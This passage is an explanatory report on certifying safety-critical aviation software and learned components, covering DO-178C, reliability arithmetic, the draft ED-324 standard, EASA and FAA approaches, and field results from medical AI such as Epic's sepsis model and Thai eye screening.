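DO-178C's objectives cover plans, requirements, code, reviews and tests, and someone outside the development team must do some of the checks. The standard is not compulsory, but the FAA's *AC 20-115D* tells developers who use it to satisfy every objective for their software's level, so excellent testing can't make up for missing requirements.

No single failure anywhere in the aircraft may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines because, as Rushby explains, many hazards arise when supposedly separate systems interact.

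The target of one in a billion began as a budget. Rushby describes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10 million hours in total. Each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece. If the fleet is to have less than one such failure in its lifetime, each of the 100 possible failures gets a share of

$$\frac{1}{10^{7}\times 100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

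Modern fleets are much larger and fly more, but the authorities have kept the figure.

### Traceability and coverage

At level A, a developer has to link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Engineers call this traceability. A reviewer can follow the links from the requirements to find any that were never implemented, and from the code to find functions that no requirement calls for.

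A simplified requirement for the spoilers might be that they deploy if the pilot has armed them and at least one main wheel carries weight:

$$\text{deploy} = \text{armed AND (left wheel OR right wheel)}$$

The three conditions have eight combinations. Level A doesn't demand a test of all eight, but it does demand modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Every condition must be true in some test and false in another, and so must the decision. The tests must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Four tests are enough here:

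| Test | Armed | Weight on left wheel | Weight on right wheel | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, and the decision's outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the left wheel in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the right. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests.

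Full coverage does not prove that the code is right. If a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(armed AND left wheel) OR right wheel", the code passes all four tests, which still achieve full MC/DC. But the spoilers would rise during every take-off, when the right wheel carries weight and the pilot has not armed them. Replacing test 2 with one in which only the right wheel carries weight and the spoilers are unarmed would reveal the mistake, and the four tests would still achieve full coverage.

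Rushby identifies three purposes that MC/DC can serve. It makes testing thorough. It also forces engineers to write requirements about as detailed as the code, because they write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Finally, it exposes code that no test based on the requirements can reach, which might otherwise run unexpectedly in flight.

### Why the rules rely on process evidence

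For simple systems, the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection as ways to find design errors. Engineers may be unable to list every possible state of a complex system or run all the tests it would need. For these systems, the agency therefore accepts evidence that the developers followed a process for finding and correcting errors, and it expects more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

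The committee that wrote DO-178 considered setting numerical limits for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that the committee dropped the idea because no existing method of estimating such errors was trustworthy enough.

This evidence is more specific than a capability-maturity level, which applies to a whole organisation. The objectives concern one product's requirements, code and test results. But the inference from good work to a reliable product is still uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a development method that has produced $n$ products, all of them reliable enough. Someone who began with no opinion of the method should give the next product a probability of success of

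$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. That is hardly enough for a flight control system.

### How long a failure-free test would take

The obvious alternative is to run the finished software and count failures. If it fails at a constant rate of $p$ per hour, the probability that it survives $t$ hours without failing is $e^{-pt}$. As with the 1,000 runway pictures, 95% confidence requires this probability to be at most 5%:

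$$e^{-pt} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Class of failure | Target per hour | Failure-free hours | One copy, running nonstop | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |

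A well-funded company could complete the test for major failures, but not the one for catastrophic failures. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

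Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system that its developers corrected after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find.

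Redundancy helps software less than it helps hardware. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. This would be extremely rare if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

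All these calculations assume that an hour of testing resembles an hour in use. Suppose one flight hour in a thousand involves a condition the tests left out, and the software fails once in ten such hours. The overall failure rate is then $0.001 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$ per hour, ten times the target for major failures, even if the software ran for 300,000 test hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

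Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepts that this relaxes the old limit on testing time. But the tester then has to trust both the simulator and the program that checks the answers.

### Combining tests with earlier beliefs

An assessor rarely starts from complete ignorance, and Bayesian statistics lets her combine what she already believes with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, without any earlier belief, $t$ hours of failure-free running give only an even chance of another $t$ hours without failure. To make a stronger prediction, she needs a stronger starting belief and a justification for it.

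Conservative Bayesian inference, a later answer to this problem, asks her for only the beliefs she can defend. It then finds the worst prediction compatible with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general formula for this. As a simple case, let the assessor be 90% sure before testing that the software has no dangerous fault, and have no further opinion. If there is a fault, it causes failures at an unknown rate $x$. After $t$ failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is at least

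$$\min_{x}\;\frac{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-2xt}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-xt}} \approx 0.97$$

The worst case is a fault with a roughly even chance of going undetected in the test, because it is then likely to appear soon afterwards. Most of the large improvement from 50% to 97% comes from the starting belief. Over a period much longer than the test, such as the lifetime of a fleet, the guaranteed figure falls back towards 90%.

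That belief should also be based on evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests starting with similar systems that had similar proof of being free of safety faults, and finding what share of them actually were. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone collects such data, for example on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

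The method also depends on whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Software may be very likely to pass a long series of related tests even when its failure rate is too high. They also showed how an assessor can include her doubts about independence in the calculation.

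*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal by Peter Bishop and colleagues to build confidence in self-driving cars in stages. Early limits on deployment contain the risk, and safe operation then supports predictions about a longer period. This could help an operator decide how fast to expand, but confidence in the first passengers' safety still depends on what was believed about the car before deployment.

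### From correct software to rare failures

The safety targets concern how often something fails, whereas DO-178C's objectives concern whether the software is correct. Moving from level B to level A makes the target a hundred times stricter and adds two objectives, one of which is MC/DC. Rushby calls this a conundrum because nobody has shown how more evidence of correctness produces a particular failure rate. His slides *Scientific Certification* state the criticism of such standards as "No causal or evidential link from processes to goals".

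He also offers a way to make the connection. Software is perfect, in his sense, if it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

Good development reduces the chance that software is imperfect, and testing puts a limit on the chance that an imperfection causes a failure. Nuclear regulators typically assume that the software is imperfect and ask for enough random testing to show that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. Aviation authorities in effect assume that any imperfection will cause a failure, so they depend entirely on making imperfection unlikely. Rushby doubts that DO-178B, the previous version of the guidelines, made imperfection as rare as 1 in a billion. From known incidents and the heavy testing of whole aircraft, he guesses that level A may have achieved only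 about 1 in 10,000.

Defenders of the rules can point to the safety record. When Rushby wrote in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying safer. Terrain warning systems had nearly eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had once caused half of all aviation deaths. The committee that revised DO-178B considered the standard strict enough and made its changes "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012).

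This record is good evidence that aviation's whole safety system works, but weaker evidence for the target of one failure in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft of one type might fly 100 million hours in 30 years. Even with no failures in that time, the $3/t$ bound would be $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, thirty times the target.

The record also can't show how much of it is due to the objectives. Rushby mentions other likely causes, such as thorough accident investigations, designs that change slowly, and experienced companies with a strong safety culture. A newcomer could meet all 71 objectives without any of those advantages. Littlewood and Strigini object that some people now use their arithmetic to defend the existing rules, on the grounds that a direct demonstration is impossible. They argue that the difficulty of measuring a failure rate is no evidence that a substitute works.

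### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rushby found that essentially all known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements, and none from programming errors. A wrong requirement later contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In each crash, one sensor gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again.

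The software did what its requirements specified. The mistake was in the earlier hazard assessment, where Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic effects, so this classification allowed a design that relied on one sensor. Tracing the code to its requirements, or testing every condition in it, would have confirmed that the software matched a dangerous specification.

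The FAA's 2024 guidance implements part of the aircraft certification law that Congress passed in 2020. Where a design depends on the crew responding to a warning, the developer should now verify that pilots will notice it and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. The FAA also says that nobody can yet put a reliable probability on crew errors. Developers therefore still rely on specialists' judgement and simulator trials to support their assumptions about the crew's response, which can determine how a failure is classified.

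### What learning breaks

In April 2021 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a joint statement of concerns about machine learning, numbered AIR6988 in the United States and ER-022 in Europe. It examines whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with the way engineers develop learned components. Later slides from their joint committee, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarise two gaps. People can't directly understand a trained model's design, and its details don't trace directly to the functions the aircraft needs.

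For the spoilers, a reviewer can match the word "armed" in the requirement to the same condition in the code. If a runway detector is required to find runways in daylight, she can trace that requirement as far as the training data, the training program and the finished parameter file. But she can't say which parameters implement "daylight", because training adjusted them all together.

Coverage loses most of its meaning as well. Much of a neural network's code repeats one small calculation, which multiplies inputs by parameters, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero:

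$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

The only decision is whether the total is positive. One test with a positive total and one with a negative total usually cover it completely, whatever the values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. The detector that looks for painted markings and the one that looks for mown grass could run the same code and get the same coverage score.

For a learned network, MC/DC serves none of the three purposes that Rushby gives for it. A handful of pictures may exercise every line, so full coverage does not show that testing was thorough. The code has so few branches that requirements can match them without being detailed. An unintended function, such as responding to grass, is in the parameters rather than in an unreachable line of code. DO-178C can still catch errors in the code that runs the network, such as a faulty multiplication routine. But Rushby had already argued,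 in the slides *Certification Opportunities for IMA*, that it is not productive to treat a learning system as just another way of implementing software and apply DO-178B to it. The joint committee has since drafted a separate standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983.

The argument from perfection, that the software will never fail, also becomes hard to use, because engineers expect a runway detector to miss some runways. The developer has to show instead that the detector's errors are rare enough, or that the rest of the aircraft will catch them. Direct testing can support the claim that major failures are rare enough, if the test flights represent the flights in service. For catastrophic failures, testing would take 3 billion hours, and the developer would have to start again after retraining the model.

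## How aviation plans to approve learned components

DO-178C covers requirements, code and tests, but a learned component's behaviour also depends on its training data. Aviation authorities therefore want a further kind of evidence, which they call learning assurance. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA defines this as planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The component must also cope with inputs absent from its training data and with disturbances such as noise.

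Europe's regulator, EASA, wrote general guidance before approving any applications, while the FAA in the United States agrees on suitable evidence for one project at a time. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a standard that both authorities could accept, as they accept DO-178C. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

### The constituent and the W

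The draft standard applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. For a runway detector, this would include the network, the code that crops and rescales each picture, and the code that converts the network's output into a position. A fault in the cropping code could cause a good network to produce wrong outputs, so it makes sense to assure the code and the network together.

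According to the slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, the draft treats sensors and processors as ordinary hardware, which can fail at random. But a new camera that renders colours differently could work perfectly and still cause errors in the network's output, just as the scanners at hospital B could cause errors in the X-ray model's. The operating conditions would have to rule out such a camera.

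Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements to the details of the design, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The draft adds a second V for learning, which makes a W:

1. System engineers decide what the constituent must do, how harmful its failure would be, and in what conditions it will operate.
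2. The developer writes requirements for the constituent, including its minimum performance.
3. The developer collects and labels data, checks that they represent the operating conditions, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
4. Engineers train the model and check it against the requirements. This completes the first V.
5. Programmers implement the trained model on aircraft hardware, following the existing standards for software and hardware.
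6. Engineers check that the installed model has kept its performance, and test it as part of the whole system.

The first step, describing the operating conditions, can be difficult because experts usually give a range for each variable, but some variables depend on each other, as an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose building the description from recorded data instead. A new situation counts as inside the operating conditions if it is close enough to situations in the record. This excludes combinations unlike any in the record, although some of them may be rare emergencies that the system needs to handle.

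Committee members had looked for an existing standard to use instead of their own. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared the committee's list of learning-assurance objectives with standards and guidelines from aviation, carmaking and industry. Only three of these covered more than half of the list. Because the committee wrote the list, the comparison mainly shows what its members thought was missing from existing documents.

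### Nothing above level C

The first issue of the standard will cover only frozen models trained on examples with known answers (supervised learning). It will go no higher than assurance level C, or the equivalent for ground-based air traffic systems, so developers cannot use it for a component that the hazard assessment puts at level A or B. It will not cover security or human factors.

The committee set these limits mainly out of caution about a new technology. Because the model does not learn in service, it cannot drift from the version that engineers tested. The ceiling at level C limits the harm if the new methods prove weaker than expected. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B. EASA has set the same limits for its first approvals because aviation has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted ways to assure it at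 levels A and B.

The ceiling also happens to be near the limit of direct testing. A failure-free test is practical for major failures, but it would take decades for hazardous ones, even with 100 copies running.

EASA expects the full rigour of whatever level the safety assessment assigns to the learned part, even if that part is only a small piece of a larger system. A developer therefore can't avoid the ceiling on those grounds.

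The standard is late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, but missed the June date. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, a year later than the target on an earlier version of the page. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, are due in June 2027.

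### EASA's AI levels and proposed rules

EASA's AI levels describe the human's role. Its paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026), lists four:

| AI level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps with information, analysis or decisions | Decides |
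| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes actions automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

These levels determine which parts of EASA's guidance apply. EASA publishes the guidance in a series of concept papers, and the second issue, from March 2024, covers AI levels 1 and 2. In it, EASA asks developers to test the model on independent data that reflect the operating conditions, and to quantify how much worse the model might perform on new inputs. They must be able to trace each version of the model back to its data and training run. Engineers and pilots need different kinds of explanation of the model's output, and the system must record data for accident investigators.

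EASA notes that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but that the agency can draw on it when setting conditions for a particular project. One of the paper's worked examples is a landing guidance system from Daedalean.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a first proposal for formal rules. It adapts the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

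The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also explores AI level 3, including operations with no person present. EASA (2026) calls the proposal a "vector of exploration" and took comments until 12 August. It is best read as a sign of what EASA may ask for later, since a technique can appear in guidance well before anyone has certified a product that uses it.

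### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose models stay fixed after release, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt in service. It plans to approve learned systems first and to begin with functions that can do little harm.

Its best-documented project is a tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The existing algorithm needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The tool is at level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded this in an approved "issue paper".

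Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry representative named Ford, who described the Collins project and saw no need to "reinvent assurance". He thinks engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. His argument is strong for the altitude tool, because the old algorithm can supply the right answer for as many test cases as Collins wants. A runway detector has no older algorithm to supply the answers, so someone has to label every picture.

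The FAA also has a complaint about ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of each model:

- how closely its output matches the expected output in the data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions;
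- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its output;
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Much the same weakness makes capability-maturity levels unsuitable as certificates. Still, the disagreement is partly about emphasis, because the committee calls its own approach performance-based, and learning assurance by definition includes meeting a stated level of performance.

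The two authorities have since coordinated more closely. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reported in June that their leaders will regularly review their joint work on certification and flight deck automation. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on American research from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

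### What 10,000 test pictures can show

The committee's slides describe a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, so a correct model is presumably one whose errors are rare enough. "Correct" can't mean right about every picture, because hardly any model would pass. The developer then has to show how rare the model's errors are.

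Suppose a frozen runway detector has been through a test of $n$ independent pictures, drawn at random from its operating conditions. Let $E_{\text{test}}$ be its share of wrong answers in the test and $E_{\text{out}}$ its true error rate in those conditions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P\big(|E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{out}}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

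For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to $\delta = 0.05$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 pictures, this gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.014$$

A detector that gets 2% of the test pictures wrong could therefore have a true error rate of up to about 3.4%. This margin of 1.4 percentage points is narrow enough to be useful for comparing products, but far too wide for aviation's targets. Even if the detector made only one decision an hour and every error counted as a major failure, the margin would be about 1,400 times the target of $10^{-5}$ per hour. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures, so shrinking it to $10^{-5}$ would take about 18 billion.

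Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare. If the detector gets all 10,000 pictures right, the tighter zero-failure bound on its error rate is 0.03%, which is still 30 times the target.

The test pictures also have to be independent. If 10,000 pictures come from 100 landings, and the detector tends to get all the pictures from a landing right or all of them wrong, the sample size is effectively 100 and the margin grows to nearly 14 percentage points.

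A developer might hope to avoid the test by using the much larger training set. The trouble is that training chose the model precisely because it did well on those pictures. The simplest correction counts the number $M$ of different models that training could have produced:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has $M = 2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. With 10,000 training pictures, $\varepsilon$ is about 33, or 3,300 percentage points, which is too large a margin to be informative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. More refined theories give smaller margins, but an untouched test set avoids the problem because the model is already fixed when the test begins.

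### From a missed sign to a safety target

A model can get one image wrong without causing the system around it, or the aircraft, to fail. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works out how model errors relate to system failures, using a system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if they are about to enter a restricted area. Pai notes that the available guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target.

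Pai starts with the whole aircraft and works down to the learned component. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so losing the warning is a minor failure, with a target of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. An earlier analysis of how the system could fail allowed missed signs at a rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. Pai halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per sign, because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight.

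The system has time to examine 12 pictures as it approaches a sign, and it confirms the sign if enough of them show it. Suppose six are enough. It then misses the sign only if the network fails on at least seven of the 12. If the network misses each picture with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is

$$\sum_{j=7}^{12}\binom{12}{j}\,q^j(1-q)^{12-j}$$

With $q = 12\%$, this is about $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$, which is within the budget. So a network that misses roughly one picture in eight could still be good enough. A lower threshold would allow more misses, but it would also make false warnings more likely, and those have their own safety target.

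However, 12 pictures of the same sign are hardly independent. As Pai explains, a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network never recognises it, all 12 pictures fail together. The system then misses at least 0.1% of signs, five times the budget, however well it does on the rest. Counting whole encounters with signs would be safer. About 15,000 independent encounters without a miss would support the budget at 95% confidence. The test would be long but possible, because the target is modest when pilots provide the main protection.

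### Putting a net under the model

Designers can also accept that the model will make errors and arrange for something else to catch them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) apply this approach in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* to systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A new generation of these systems chooses its advice from tables. One table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

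A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers compare the network with the table at every entry and store the correct value wherever the network is wrong in a small second table, called the safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. If the original table had a million entries and the network reproduced 97% of them, the safety net would need to hold 30,000 corrections.

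The combination gives the right advice for every entry in the original table. In the researchers' tests, it was almost 1,000 times smaller than that table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than 10 times smaller for vertical ones. A better network needs a smaller safety net, but a large enough safety net would make even a bad network safe.

These tests used simplified tables. In the horizontal version, for example, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The full tables could be up to 10,000 times larger. Real encounters also fall between the entries, so either the system must round them to the nearest entry or its developers must provide separate evidence of how the network behaves in between. Since wrong advice could cause a collision, EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B might still rule the system out.

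The method works because the original table defines the right answer. Nobody has such a table for runway pictures, so a runway detector would need a different kind of check, such as a conventional program that compares the detector's position estimate with satellite navigation. Suppose the detector gives a dangerously wrong position once in 1,000 hours and the check misses one in 100 of these errors. A wrong position would then get through once in 100,000 hours, which meets the target for major failures. The developer would have to show that the check catches 99% of the detector's errors, including those at airports where both perform poorly.

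### Estimating a helicopter's weight

A project from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA follows a learned component through much of this process. Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight, so operators add up cautious estimates for the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and help mechanics decide when to replace parts. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates take-off weight from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals.

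The team assumed that a safety assessment would assign level C. No formula gives the right weight for every set of measurements, so the performance requirements are statistical:

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Upper end of the 99% confidence interval for that error | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the model explains | Above 80% | 84.9% |
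| Lower end of the 99% confidence interval for that share | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

The team calculated that it needed at least 1,811 test samples to estimate the average error to within 5% of its value with 99% confidence, and it had 2,110. The calculation treats the samples as independent, so the real margin would be wider if many of them came from the same few helicopters carrying similar loads.

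A more important limitation is that these requirements limit only the average error. If the estimate were wrong by 20% of the maximum weight on one take-off in 1,000, the average error would rise by only 0.02 percentage points. The danger of such an error depends on how the terrain warning system uses the estimate. A certifier would want a separate limit on large errors, derived from the safety target in the way Pai suggests.

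Other requirements concern the calculation itself. A tiny change in the inputs must not noticeably change the estimate. The team also proved mathematically that no intermediate result could become too large for its number format, the kind of fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5. The paper calls this robustness, but it is much narrower than the ability to cope with unfamiliar flights.

Two other functions are meant to recognise unfamiliar flights. One uses simple rules to reject measurements outside the declared ranges. The other is a second learned model that looks for unusual data and is trained without labelled examples. ED-324's first issue excludes this unsupervised learning, so the standard would cover the weight estimator but not the learned model that helps to safeguard it.

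The last step was to move the network to aircraft computers. The team required its output to match the trained model's bit for bit, so that the earlier test results would still apply. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format passed. The ninth failed because the processor combined a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which rounded the result differently.

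Valot and colleagues present this work as a good starting point for certification. They assumed the assurance level and left several parts of the full process out of the project, including the worst-case running time.

### No confirmed certificate yet

No authority appears to have publicly announced a certificate for a learned component in an aircraft, although several forecasts put the first one in 2025. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for PilotEye, a camera system that spots nearby aircraft and birds, which it was developing with the American manufacturer Avidyne. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

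The clearest documented progress is the FAA's agreement with Collins on the altitude tool, at level D. The agreement settles what evidence the FAA will accept, but Collins would still have to supply that evidence for a finished product and get the product approved.

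## Test and field results when the model stays the same

A test supports a certificate only if its results also hold in service. The test-to-deployment gap is the difference between how a system behaves in evaluation and in use. Aviation has no record of certified learned components from which to measure this gap, so the evidence has to come from fields where companies have already released models, mainly medicine and driverless cars.

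Field results can differ from test results even if the model doesn't change. The inputs in use may not match those in the test, the users may differ from the testers, or the test may have measured the wrong outcome. Real cases often involve more than one of these causes.

### A sepsis warning that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scores every patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic had built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

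Researchers usually judge such a model by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues got 0.63 when they checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

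At the alert setting examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, and about 12% of those stays involved sepsis. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other two-thirds.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained the difference in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two groups had measured different things.

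The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, a score that jumps at one o'clock may be correct, but she learns nothing new from it. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation in which the model did no better than chance when it was given only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

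The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis and cancer were more common, according to a comparison of nine hospitals over more than 800,000 encounters reported in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside estimates of the model's AUC range from 0.47 to 0.83. The highest matches Epic's own figure, and the lowest is worse than chance. A hospital could find out how well the model worked there only by testing it on its own patients.

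### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An older case from Thailand shows a different kind of gap between test and field results. Google had developed a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the model on 25,326 pictures from Thai patients. The model found 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders found 74%. It also correctly cleared 96% of the cases that did not need referral. All the pictures in the test were good enough to grade.

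Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 pictures as too poor to grade. Few clinics had a room they could darken, and slow internet connections held up the queue.

Rejecting a poor picture is safer than guessing. But if the model had found 97% of the disease in the 79% of pictures it accepted, and disease was equally common in the pictures it rejected, it would have flagged only $0.79 \times 0.97 \approx 77\%$ of all cases, and someone else would have had to find the rest.

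The later results were better. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where retina specialists checked the system's readings. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists found 84.8%. The two Thai tests used different definitions of disease, so 97% and 91.4% aren't directly comparable. But the model could evidently read Thai retinas well in ordinary clinics. The early trouble came mostly from the clinics' rooms, cameras and internet connections.

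### Good answers alone, poor answers with the public

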